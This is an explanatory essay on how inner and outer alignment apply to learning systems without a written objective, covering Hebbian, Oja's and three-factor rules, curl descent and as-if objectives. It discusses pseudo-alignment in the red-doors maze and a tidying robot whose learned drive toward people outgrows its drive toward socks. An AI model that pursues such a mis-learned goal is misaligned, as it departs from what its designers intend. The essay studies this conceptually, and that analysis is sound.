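# What alignment means for systems trained without a global objective

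## Inner and outer alignment, and learning by local rules

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial systems do what their designers want. Much of the field divides the problem in two. *Outer alignment* is agreement between what the designers want and the training objective, a single number that training should raise or lower. This number is computed from the system's behaviour or internal settings. *Inner alignment* is agreement between that objective and the goal the trained system pursues. Both definitions require an objective, which is not a problem for almost every large AI system now in use, because engineers write the objective down before training begins.

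Some learning systems have no global objective. In animal brains, certain computer chips and a fairly small family of experimental networks, each connection changes according to what happens at that connection, and the system's behaviour results from many of these small changes. Such a system may still end up seeking some things and avoiding others. But there is no objective to compare its goal with, so the standard definitions of inner and outer alignment don't apply to it as written.

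### Training on a single number

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs and sends on a result. The weights determine what the network does. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand.

Instead, engineers write a loss function, which scores the network's performance as a single number, where lower is better. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For each weight, it calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase, so gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite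 direction. Testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so engineers use backpropagation, which calculates all the slopes in one pass from the network's output back to its input.

Two weights in a row are enough to show what is global about this. An input $x$ passes through a weight $w_1$ to a middle unit $h$, and $h$ passes through a weight $w_2$ to the output $y$, so that $h = w_1x$ and $y = w_2h$. Let the loss be half the squared distance from a target $t$, that is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$. The slopes are then

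$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y-t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y-t)\,w_2\,x.$$

With $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 2$ and a target of 3, the output is 1 and the loss is 2. The slopes of the loss are −1 for $w_2$ and −4 for $w_1$. Subtracting one tenth of its slope from each weight raises $w_2$ to 2.1 and $w_1$ to 0.9, which lowers the loss to about 0.62.

The formula for $w_1$ contains the error at the output and the value of $w_2$. Neither is present at the first connection, so something has to carry them back there. In a deep network, the formula for a weight includes terms from every layer between that weight and the output. "Global" here means that each weight, wherever it is in the network, changes according to its effect on one number.

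Developers train leading AI models by backpropagation on explicit losses, and then usually on explicit rewards, which are scores that training raises instead of lowering. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical drawback of backpropagation, which is that a layer can neither update nor free its memory until the gradient has travelled back through all the deeper layers. Much of the engineering interest in local learning comes from wanting to avoid this delay and has nothing to do with alignment.

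### The definitions and the red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms inner and outer alignment. It defines an optimizer strictly as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without running any search.

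Training a network is also a search through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to select among possible systems the *base objective*. Sometimes the trained network is itself an optimizer, for instance because it plans. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is Greek for below, the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to select among its own possible outputs the *mesa-objective*. The programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training.

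Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

Their toy example is a maze in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red, so rewarding the agent for reaching something red would have given exactly the same rewards, and no one could have told from the training record which objective the agent had learned. If the programmers then put the trained agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, as the base objective requires, or it may navigate competently to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the second outcome pseudo-alignment, meaning that the agent agrees with the base objective on past training data but not elsewhere.

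The base objective is the loss function or, in reinforcement learning, the expected total reward. Outer alignment compares it with the programmers' intention, and inner alignment compares it with the mesa-objective. Of these technical terms, only "mesa-objective" could still apply without a loss function, because the criterion a network uses to rank its plans is a fact about the network's inner workings. Even this term depends indirectly on a loss, because a mesa-optimizer is by definition something that a base optimizer found.

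Hubinger and colleagues extend the scheme beyond losses that somebody wrote down. They treat biological evolution as a base optimizer whose objective is, to a first approximation, reproductive fitness, and human brains as mesa-optimizers that mostly have other objectives. They add that the analogy would not stand up to close scrutiny. Both evolution and machine learning still involve selection, in which something favours the candidates, out of many, that do better on a criterion.

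The distinction between inner and outer alignment generally applies to methods that search a large space of possible models for one that scores well, which includes most recent machine learning. It doesn't fit much of the AI research done before 2000, and it may not fit future methods. A system with many hand-written parts may have an inner alignment problem in one component but not in another. When learning doesn't involve scoring candidate models, alignment needs a different definition, and alignment theorists have proposed several.

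A mesa-objective requires an explicit internal search, but a system can steer towards an outcome without one. The rest of this section therefore uses the broader term *learned goal* for any outcome that a trained system itself steers towards, however it does so.

### Rules that use only what is at the connection

A local rule changes a connection using only signals available at that connection. The oldest and simplest is the Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units on both sides are active together:

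$$\Delta w = \eta \times x \times y.$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in the weight, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a brain, $x$ is the firing of the sending neuron, $y$ is the firing of the receiving neuron, $w$ is the strength of the synapse, the junction between them, and $\eta$ is how readily that synapse changes. In some analogue chips, the weight is an electrical conductance, which changes with the voltage across the component or the current through it.

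In the two-weight network, with a learning rate of 0.1, the Hebbian rule raises $w_1$ by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the target were −3 instead of 3, gradient descent would now lower $w_1$, but the Hebbian change would still be +0.05 because the rule uses neither the target nor the error.

In this plain form the rule has a well-known defect. Take a unit with a single input, so that $y = wx$. The change is then $\eta w x^2$, and each repetition multiplies the weight by $1 + \eta x^2$. With a rate of 0.1 and an input of 1 that is a factor of 1.1 every time: 117-fold growth after 50 repetitions and nearly 14,000-fold after 100. A stronger weight gives a stronger output, which gives a larger increase, and nothing in the formula stops it. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, use a standard repair known as Oja's rule, which subtracts a forgetting term that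 grows with the output:

$$\Delta w = \eta \, y \,(x - y\,w).$$

For the single unit with an input of 1, the weight update becomes $\eta w(1 - w^2)$. The weight grows from any small positive value and settles at 1. The corrected rule is still local because it uses only the input, the output and the weight.

Real synapses are more complicated. In *NeuroTrain*, a survey of local rules for networks that communicate in brief pulses, Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026) describe spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse tends to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and to weaken when the order is reversed. They also stress that biological learning draws on several other processes, including regulation that keeps activity stable and chemical signals that modify plasticity.

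Those chemical signals give the *three-factor rule*:

$$\Delta w = \eta \times x \times y \times m.$$

The new term $m$ is a gating signal sent to many connections at once. When $m$ is zero, a connection doesn't change, however active its two neurons are. When $m$ is negative, activity that would have strengthened the connection weakens it. Dopamine is the usual biological example, and Hua and colleagues cite evidence that it both controls whether Hebbian change occurs and can reverse its direction. At any one synapse, $m$ is the amount of the chemical present, so the rule is still local even though its third factor comes from elsewhere.

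Thanks and other rewards tend to arrive after the activity that earned them has stopped. An *eligibility trace* lets a synapse learn from them despite the delay. In *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (2026), each synapse keeps a fading record of recent joint activity, and a later gating signal acts on whatever remains of it.

The formula does not specify where $m$ comes from, so knowing that a system uses a three-factor rule is not enough to tell whether it has an objective. According to *TESS* (2025), which presents a local rule of this kind, designers typically derive $m$ from the gradient of a loss function or from a reward. *Building Supervision into Hebbian Plasticity through Spike Agreement* (2026) sets $m$ to +1 when the network classifies an example correctly and to −1 when it does not. Hua and colleagues go furthest, using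 the sign of the backpropagated gradient itself as $m$, so that the local part of the rule determines the size of each weight change and an ordinary global loss determines its direction.

### Where local rules are in use, and how far they scale

Brains are the main example of systems that learn by local rules, and the second is neuromorphic hardware, chips laid out somewhat like nervous tissue, with memory and processing in the same place and little central coordination. Sending exact errors across such a chip is awkward, which Caviglia and colleagues give as a main reason for the interest in local learning. Not every neuromorphic chip learns. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) separates devices such as IBM's TrueNorth, which run weights trained on ordinary computers, from devices such as Intel's Loihi, which can change their own weights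 as they run. *Syn2Logic* (2026) describes a very small chip of the second type, with 168 working synapses. A "learn" signal sent with the data opens a gate on the local rule. Without the signal, the gate closes within milliseconds and the weights stay fixed. The chip learned from a single pass through 1,594 training segments, with no labels.

The third field that studies local learning rules is artificial networks, where the size of the largest locally trained system depends heavily on how local the rule has to be.

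On the loosest definition, local learning has been used to train a language model with 2 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues split a 24-layer network into two or four modules and let no gradient pass between them. Each module learns to predict the next word through its own small auxiliary head. After training on 15 billion tokens (word fragments), the two-module version averaged 45.8% on six standard tests without task-specific training, and the four-module version averaged 45.3%, compared with 46.1% for the same network trained with full backpropagation. But each module is six or twelve layers deep, and every weight inside it follows the gradient of an explicit loss. The method replaces one global objective with a few objectives that each cover part of the network, so inner and outer alignment apply to it with little change.

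Even this mild cut makes predictions worse. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models of roughly 125 and 400 million parameters in much the same way as Yin and colleagues, but without the shared output layer. For the simplest design at the smaller size, going from two blocks to four widened the gap with full backpropagation from 0.046 to 0.132 nats (a unit of prediction loss). The first block reached nearly the loss of the whole stack, and the later blocks barely improved on what they received. Each block had learned to make predictions itself and did little to produce useful input for the next. At four blocks, the gap was somewhat smaller in the larger model.

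If every weight must instead change using only the signals next to it, the largest result of 2025 or 2026 that clearly qualifies is an image classifier with about 63 million weights, counting from its published architecture. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes this ten-layer predictive coding network, which compares each layer's activity with a prediction made from the layer before. Training nudges the output slightly towards the right answer and slightly away from it, letting the activity of all the layers settle each time. Each weight then changes according to the prediction error on one side of it and the activity on the other. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories, the network's first guess was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for backpropagation.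 Training took 18 days on one processor, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation.

This network also has a written objective, an explicit cost function that produces the nudge. As the nudge gets smaller, the local changes approach the gradient that backpropagation would have computed. Kerjan and colleagues also tried a variant that moves the outputs part of the way to the correct values without defining a cost. Its weight changes do not in general minimise any function, and it did clearly worse than the best nudged version on a smaller version of ImageNet. A local rule can therefore follow a global objective very closely or follow none, and the two cases may look much alike from a single connection.

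Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) write in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* that the performance of predictive coding usually degrades beyond about seven layers, because the early layers receive almost no learning signal. They joined the ends of a short network into a loop and trained it as a language model on two small text collections, TinyStories and WikiText-103. As of November 2026, these were the largest text collections on which anyone had tried predictive coding, so the method is still very far from commercial language models.

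Purely Hebbian rules, in which no error signal reaches the weights, fall much further behind. *SoftHebb*, a method from *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022), adds competition between units to the Hebbian rule and learns image features without labels. It scored 27.3% on ImageNet, compared with 14.0% for the same network with random weights. In the comparison by Hua and colleagues, SoftHebb scored 26.08% and backpropagation 58.84% on the same architecture. Their own hybrid scored 73.14% on a larger architecture, within three points of backpropagation, but that method's third factor is the sign of the gradient. The contrast suggests that much of what Hebbian learning lacks at scale is information about a global loss.

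Local rules do better on smaller problems. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) reports accuracy of about 98.2% on handwritten digits and 80.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using labels to guide the Hebbian changes and no gradients. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) reaches 42.31% with a local Hebbian rule on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, ahead of the conventional networks it was compared with. However, *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) found that strictly local Hebbian variants did not scale reliably to deeper networks. Many systems in this literature also train their final part with gradients. In *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026), for example, unsupervised local rules build the whole internal representation,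 and gradient descent trains only the last layer, which turns that representation into category labels.

Nobody has trained anything close to a leading AI model with local rules and no written objective. Only small artificial systems and animals learn this way, and the case is worth taking seriously because animals do.

### The tidying robot

An imaginary robot illustrates the issues better than an image classifier does. Its designers want a tidy floor. The robot senses two features of its situation, "sock put in basket" and "person nearby", each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. A weighted connection runs from each feature to the robot's drive to seek situations with that feature. The robot does nothing to bring about a feature whose weight is near zero, but goes out of its way to bring about one whose weight is large.

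There is also a "thank you" button. A press sends a gating signal to both connections, $m = 1$, and at all other times $m = 0$. Each weight follows the three-factor rule:

$$\Delta w_{\text{sock}} = \eta\, x_{\text{sock}}\, y_{\text{sock}}\, m, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{person}} = \eta\, x_{\text{person}}\, y_{\text{person}}\, m,$$

where $x$ is the feature and $y$ the activity of the drive it feeds, here just the weight times the feature. An eligibility trace covers the second or two between the sock landing and the press. To prevent runaway growth, the designers cap each weight at 1.

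This design contains no score. The robot has no component that counts presses, estimates how many more presses a different weight would bring, or compares one setting of the weights with another. A reinforcement-learning researcher might reply that each press is a reward of 1 and that the total number of presses is the objective. That would be an *as-if objective*, a function that a learning rule can be described as optimising although nobody specified it. The description is accurate only if the weights actually change in a way that raises the total, and no step in the rule ensures that they do.

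Suppose someone uses the robot for a day, with both weights starting at 0.1 and a rate of 0.1. The person presses the button twenty times, sixteen times for a sock and four times for something else, such as getting out of the way. The person has to be near the robot to press the button, so "person nearby" is present at all twenty presses. Each press multiplies the weight of every feature present by 1.1. By evening the sock weight is about 0.46 and the person weight is about 0.67. The robot has acquired some drive to put socks in the basket and a stronger drive to be around people.

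As in the maze, two features occurred together during the robot's training, and the one the designers cared about was not the one that training strengthened most. In the maze, the reward function defines what the agent was trained to do, and an agent that seeks red departs from it. The robot has no such function. Its designers can still state what they want, and an observer may be able to work out what the robot seeks, but the usual definitions of outer and inner alignment compare each of these with a training objective, which is missing here.

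## What it means for a learning process to have no objective

"Having no objective" can mean three different things, and a learning rule may fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

In the weakest sense, a learning process has no objective if nobody wrote one down. The tidying robot has no objective in this sense, as anyone can check by reading its design.

A stronger claim is that the weight changes are not the gradient of any function. Designers who never thought about an objective may still have picked a rule that exactly follows the gradient of some function, so testing this claim takes some calculus rather than a reading of the design.

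In the strongest sense, a learning process has no objective if no score that depends only on the weights improves whenever the weights are changing, wherever they started. A learning rule can improve such a score without following any gradient, just as a hiker can gain height with every step without ever taking the steepest way up.

A rule that follows a function's gradient in small steps improves that function's value, so a rule that improves no score can't be following a gradient. This is separate from whether anyone wrote an objective down, because engineers can write one down and then train with updates that don't follow its gradient, as they often do in reinforcement learning.

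The usual definitions of alignment refer to a written objective. When a system has none, an obvious repair is to substitute an as-if objective. Whether this works depends on whether the learning rule has an as-if objective and whether it has more than one.

### A test for gradients

A learning rule gives an average change for each weight, and this change usually depends on the current values of the other weights too. Let $F_1$ be the average change in the first weight, $F_2$ the average change in the second, and so on. If the rule follows the gradient of some function $f$, then $F_1 = \partial f/\partial w_1$ and $F_2 = \partial f/\partial w_2$. Differentiating a smooth function with respect to two variables gives the same answer in either order (the Clairaut–Schwarz theorem), so

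$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_1\,\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial w_1},$$

and the same must hold for every pair of weights. A small change in one weight has to affect the learning of another exactly as much as the reverse. Laid out as a matrix, these derivatives must be symmetric about the diagonal. A single unequal pair rules out every possible $f$, including functions nobody has thought of. For smooth rules that apply at all values of the weights, the converse also holds: if every pair matches, some $f$ exists.

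Gradient descent automatically passes this test because the changes to all the weights come from the same loss. In the two-weight network from the previous section, with an input of 1 and a target $t$, it changes $w_1$ in proportion to $w_2(t - w_1w_2)$ and $w_2$ in proportion to $w_1(t - w_1w_2)$. Both cross-derivatives are $t - 2w_1w_2$.

Nothing forces local rules to show this agreement, but some do. For a single unit with several inputs under the plain Hebbian rule, the change in weight $i$ is $x_i y$. Its derivative with respect to weight $j$ is $x_i x_j$, which stays the same when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. The rule follows the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, half the squared output, uphill. This function has no maximum, which is another way to see why the weights grow without bound.

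In the two-weight network, where one connection feeds the next, the same rule changes the first weight in proportion to $w_1$ and the second in proportion to $w_1^2 w_2$. The second weight doesn't affect how the first one learns, so one cross-derivative is 0, while the other is $2w_1w_2$. Because these differ, the plain Hebbian rule fails the test once the network has one more layer.

### Oja's rule

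Oja's rule, the Hebbian rule with a forgetting term, is the standard example of a local rule that nobody derived from a global objective. According to *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), Erkki Oja introduced it in 1982 to stabilize Hebbian learning and showed that a unit following it approximates principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which data vary most. *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) explains that the forgetting term comes from requiring the weights to keep a constant overall length.

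Suppose a unit has two uncorrelated inputs that average zero, the first with a variance of 3 and the second with a variance of 1. Averaging Oja's rule over many inputs gives

$$F_1 = 3w_1 - s\,w_1, \qquad F_2 = w_2 - s\,w_2, \qquad s = 3w_1^2 + w_2^2,$$

where $s$ is the variance of the unit's output. The cross-derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial w_2} = -2w_1w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial w_1} = -6w_1w_2.$$

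These are unequal whenever both weights are nonzero, so the rule isn't the ordinary gradient of any function. (If the two inputs had the same variance, it would be.)

The weights still converge to a definite direction. Let $r = w_2/w_1$. Its rate of change is $-2r$, because the terms containing $s$ cancel, so $r$ shrinks as $e^{-2t}$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of examples seen. The unit gradually stops responding to its second input and responds only to the first, which varies more.

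A natural score for this is the captured variance, meaning the output variance the unit would have if its weights were rescaled to a length of 1:

$$V = \frac{3w_1^2 + w_2^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2} = 1 + \frac{2}{1 + r^2}.$$

Since $r^2$ never grows, $V$ never falls. Starting from equal weights, it rises from 2 to about 2.96 by $t = 1$, and it can't exceed 3. The one exception is a unit that starts with $w_1$ at exactly zero, which stays at $V = 1$.

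Captured variance is one of several candidates. Let $n = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the squared length of the weights. Its rate of change is $2s(1-n)$, which is positive when the weights are too short and negative when they are too long, so the distance from unit length also shrinks throughout. The average squared error in reconstructing the inputs from the output never rises either. Any positive combination of these scores also works. The rule can therefore be correctly described as capturing variance, regulating its weights or compressing data.

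Not every plausible score works. The plain output variance $s$ falls from 12 to 3 if the weights start at (2, 0).

There is also a way to turn the rule into a gradient. Multiply the first component by 3, the variance of its input, and both cross-derivatives become $-6w_1w_2$. The rescaled rule is the gradient of

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}(9w_1^2 + w_2^2) - \tfrac{1}{4}(3w_1^2 + w_2^2)^2.$$

*Frame Theoretical Derivation of Three Factor Learning Rule for Oja's Subspace Rule* (2026) makes the corresponding repair for a version of the rule with several output units, and points out that this amounts to changing the *metric*, the formula for the distance between two settings of the weights. In the new metric, a step along $w_1$ is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as before, and Oja's rule moves exactly in the direction of steepest ascent on $G$.

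This explains why the literature seems to disagree about whether Oja's rule has an objective. *On the achievability of blind source separation for high-dimensional nonlinear source mixtures* (2018) states that the version with several outputs has no cost function, but adds that gradient descent on the reconstruction error differs from it only by a term that hardly affects its behaviour. *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics* (2026) classifies the single-unit rule as "implicit optimization", because a Lyapunov function (one that changes in only one direction as the system evolves) governs its learning. Both are right, because Oja's rule has no written objective and follows no ordinary gradient, but it improves a family of scores.

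### Curl descent

Some learning rules do not improve any score. In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) construct one by reversing the sign of gradient descent at some connections, so that those connections change in the direction that increases the loss. Their motive is biological, since real synapses follow diverse rules, some Hebbian and some anti-Hebbian, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that coordinates them.

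Their smallest example is the two-weight network with the second weight's rule reversed. Write $s$ for the target output (no longer a variance), and let the input be 1:

$$\dot w_1 = w_2(s - w_1w_2), \qquad \dot w_2 = -w_1(s - w_1w_2).$$

The dots stand for rates of change when the steps are very small. The cross-derivatives are now $s - 2w_1w_2$ and its negative, so the rule fails the symmetry test.

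Set $s = 1$. The network is perfect whenever $w_1w_2 = 1$, which includes the settings (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5). Both have zero loss, and ordinary gradient descent would be content with either. To see what the altered rule does near them, let $e = 1 - w_1w_2$ be the remaining error. A line of algebra gives

$$\dot e = (w_1^2 - w_2^2)\,e.$$

The correct rule at the first weight shrinks the error at a rate of $w_2^2$, and the reversed rule at the second weight amplifies it at a rate of $w_1^2$, so the error's net growth rate is $w_1^2 - w_2^2$. At (0.5, 2) this is −3.75, so small errors die out and the solution is stable. At (2, 0.5) it is +3.75, so any small disturbance drives the weights away from a perfect solution.

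The rate of change of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is $2w_1w_2e - 2w_1w_2e = 0$, so the sum of squares never changes and the weights can only move around a circle centred on the origin. The two solutions above lie on the same circle because both have a sum of squares of 4.25. A nudge from (2, 0.5) in one direction sends the weights round the circle to (0.5, 2), and on the way the loss rises from zero to about 0.63 before returning to zero.

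Small circles contain no perfect solution. Since $(w_1 - w_2)^2$ can't be negative, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is at least $2w_1w_2$, which is 2 at any perfect solution. A network that starts with $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ below 2 can therefore never reach one, and it circles forever. From (1, 0), for example, it returns to its starting point after about 7.3 units of time, and the loss swings between 0.125 and 1.125 twice on each lap. For a general target $s$, the boundary is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 2s$. Ninou and colleagues give it as $s$, which appears to be a mistake, because no circle with a sum between $s$ and $2s$ contains a solution.

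After a full lap, the weights are back where they began. Any score that depends only on the weights is therefore back at its starting value too, so it can't have been improving throughout the lap.

The argument assumes very small steps. With a finite learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the sum of squares by $1 + \eta^2e^2$, and the weights spiral slowly outwards, possibly far enough to reach a solution. The sum of squares is then a score that increases with every step, although it would be odd to call it the network's purpose.

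Larger networks tolerate a surprising amount of this. Ninou and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and a single output that learn to imitate a "teacher" network of the same shape. They reversed the rule for all the connections leaving some of the input or hidden neurons and calculated when the perfect solutions become unstable. For connections into the hidden layer, stability depends mostly on the compression ratio, which is the number of inputs divided by the number of hidden units. The solutions become unstable once this ratio exceeds about 0.3, almost regardless of how many connections follow the reversed rule. In the readout layer, which connects the hidden units to the output, the number of connections following the reversed rule matters much more, and the solutions can be stable only if at most half of them do.

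In simulations with 220 neurons, unstable hidden layers produced chaotic learning and large errors. Unstable readout layers often still performed well, because after the error shot up, the weights settled at a different solution with low error.

In a nonlinear network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, reversing the learning rule for one of the 1,010 weights made learning faster than gradient descent. Some advantage remained with up to half of the readout weights reversed, but it vanished when the teacher network was too complex for either method to learn well. The proposed explanation is that gradient descent slows down near saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum, and a rule that can temporarily increase the loss escapes sooner. These are small networks on artificial tasks, so they don't establish that brains benefit in this way, but they do show that a process can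 reduce a loss efficiently without following the gradient of any function.

Most learning in brains probably fails the symmetry test. The same paper analyses networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in which every synapse follows an ordinary Hebbian rule with decay. To a first approximation, learning in these networks follows a gradient only if the wiring is special, for instance if the inhibitory neurons receive no outside input. A well-known model by Pehlevan, Hu and Chklovskii (2015) has this kind of wiring, and its Hebbian and anti-Hebbian rules optimise a definite function.

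### Why as-if objectives are cheap

Oja's rule became a gradient after a change of metric. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that any learning rule that improves some score over a given time window is similarly equivalent to *natural gradient descent*. In natural gradient descent, the weights move in the steepest direction under a metric that may differ from the ordinary one. The theorem covers all such rules in continuous time, and rules with discrete steps if the steps are small enough and the score is smooth.

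The proof is short. Let $y$ be the steepest way down the loss in the ordinary metric, and let $g$ be the direction in which the rule actually moves the weights. If the loss is falling, $g$ points at least partly downhill, so the angle between $g$ and $y$ is less than 90 degrees and $y \cdot g$ is positive. What the proof needs is a matrix $M$ that is a legitimate metric (symmetric, and giving every nonzero step a positive length) and that turns $g$ into $y$. Then $g = M^{-1}y$, which is the formula for natural gradient descent. One can write such a matrix down directly:

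$$M = \frac{y\,y^{\top}}{y \cdot g} + \sum_i u_i u_i^{\top},$$

where the vectors $u_i$ span all the directions at right angles to $g$. Applied to $g$, the sum vanishes and the first term gives $y$. Every nonzero step has a positive length because a step with no length would have to lie along $g$ and also be at right angles to $y$, and $y \cdot g > 0$ excludes that.

For example, suppose the steepest way down is $y = (1, 0)$ and the rule moves the weights by $g = (1, 1)$ instead. Then

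$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + c & -c \\ -c & c \end{pmatrix}$$

works for every positive number $c$. Each of these metrics makes the rule's sideways route the steepest one.

The score doesn't have to improve at every moment. Suppose the loss is always lower at the end of a window of fixed length than at the beginning, even if it rises in between. The average loss over a sliding window of that length then falls continuously, and the proof uses that average. Shoji and colleagues conjecture that some version of the result holds for any sequence of updates that improves a score overall.

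The conclusion that the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes reads too much into the theorem. The theorem assumes that some score is improving and adds a metric under which that improvement looks as steep as possible. This metric is constructed after the fact from the rule's own behaviour, and it can differ at every setting of the weights and at every moment. Knowing that it exists doesn't help predict what the rule will do next.

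The theorem also doesn't single out one score. Oja's rule improves captured variance, closeness to unit length and reconstruction error. Wherever the gradient of one of these scores isn't zero, the construction gives metrics under which the rule is steepest ascent or descent on that score.

The tidying robot makes the point more bluntly. If the person pressed the button at a fixed rate whatever the robot did, each weight's average change would depend only on that weight. The cross-derivatives would both be zero, and the robot would be following a true gradient. With the proportions from its first day, in which a person was nearby at every press and a sock was involved in 80% of them, the function is

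$$0.4\,w_{\text{sock}}^2 + 0.5\,w_{\text{person}}^2$$

up to the cap on the weights. It's a perfectly good as-if objective, and it contains nothing about tidy floors.

In reality the rate isn't fixed. A robot more strongly attracted to socks gets more presses, which also strengthen its attraction to people. A robot more strongly attracted to people may get more presses too, or may just get in the way. These two effects need not be equal, so the robot will generally fail the symmetry test. But a press never weakens a connection, so each press increases the total weight until the weights reach the cap. By the theorem, the robot is doing natural gradient ascent on its total weight. It is also doing so on twice the sock weight plus the person weight, or on any other sum of the two with positive coefficients.

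This is a serious problem for using as-if objectives to define alignment. If outer alignment meant that some as-if objective matched the designers' wishes, a developer could choose the most flattering one. The sock weight never falls, so the developer could truthfully report that training optimises the robot's interest in picking up socks, while concealing its stronger interest in people.

One could rank as-if objectives by how much they distort the geometry. Shoji and colleagues provide a measure, the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretching that the metric applies. For the least distorting metric, this ratio is 1 when the rule follows the ordinary gradient, about 5.8 when it is 45 degrees off, and about 131 at 80 degrees. Preferring low ratios would exclude the most contrived descriptions. However, the angle depends on the units used for each weight, and low distortion has no obvious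 connection with what the designers care about.

The theorem has some content, because its premise can be false. Ninou and colleagues point out that their two-weight network doesn't satisfy the premise when the weights start small.

The *free energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a similar but much broader claim. The claim is roughly that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings over time behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy, an upper bound on how improbable the system's sensory states are under an implicit model of the world. On this view, a bacterium has an objective, and so does a brain, whether or not its synapses follow any gradient.

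The main objection to the free energy principle is that it can describe nearly everything that persists, so it rules out very little. A robot that tidies and a robot that follows people around both persist, and we can describe either as minimising free energy by giving it a suitable model. The model then contains all the information about what the robot seeks, and someone still has to work out that model by other means. Friston compares the principle to the principle of stationary action in physics, which is a framework for building theories and not a hypothesis to test. That is a reasonable defence of it as mathematics, but it means the principle can't supply the missing training objective.

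### Updates that follow no gradient in mainstream AI

Like brains and Hebbian networks, several standard machine learning methods use updates that aren't the gradient of any function, even though their designers wrote down objectives.

The oldest is temporal-difference learning, which trains a system to predict how much reward it will collect in future. When an agent moves from state A to state B and receives a reward $r$, the method compares its old prediction $V(A)$ with the reward plus its prediction for B, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ because later rewards count for less. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to narrow the gap:

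$$\Delta\theta = \big(r + \gamma V(B) - V(A)\big)\,\frac{\partial V(A)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The update's target, $r + \gamma V(B)$, also depends on the weights, but the update treats it as fixed, so this only resembles gradient descent on a squared error. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (Ollivier, 2018) describes the step as moving $V(A)$ towards the current target while ignoring that the target will change as well.

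Etienne Barnard showed in 1993 that such updates are not true gradient descent. In the simplest case, each state has its own weight. If the agent goes from state A to state B but never back, raising the prediction for B by 1 raises the next change at A by $\gamma$, while raising the prediction for A doesn't affect learning at B. One cross-derivative is therefore positive and the other is zero, but they would be equal if the updates followed a gradient. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) uses the same argument for predictors that are linear in their weights.

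The asymmetry arises because the agent makes some moves more often than their reverse. Ollivier proves that the average update is an exact gradient if the agent makes each move as often as its reverse, as it would when wandering at random through a network of two-way streets. Most tasks don't meet this condition because they involve steps that the agent can't undo.

Temporal-difference learning often works anyway. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) shows that for linear predictors the average update has the same pull towards the solution as a true gradient, plus a sideways component. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) gives a more general condition on the matrix of derivatives under which each small average step brings the weights closer to a fixed point, where learning stops. The distance to that point is then a score that improves throughout,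 even though the update is not a gradient, as with Oja's rule. With neural networks the condition can fail, and the predictions can then diverge.

Policy-gradient methods train the agent's behaviour directly, by making actions more likely when they lead to more reward. The gradient of the discounted reward applies the discount twice, once to the rewards that follow an action and once to the action itself, according to how late in the episode it occurs. Most implementations leave out the second discount, and *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

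Their counterexample has two decisions, each with its own weight. The agent must choose correctly in the first state to reach the second, and correctly again there to get a reward of 1. The usual update multiplies the credit for the first choice by $\gamma$, because the reward is one step away, but gives the second choice full credit. One cross-derivative is therefore $\gamma$ times the other, so they differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

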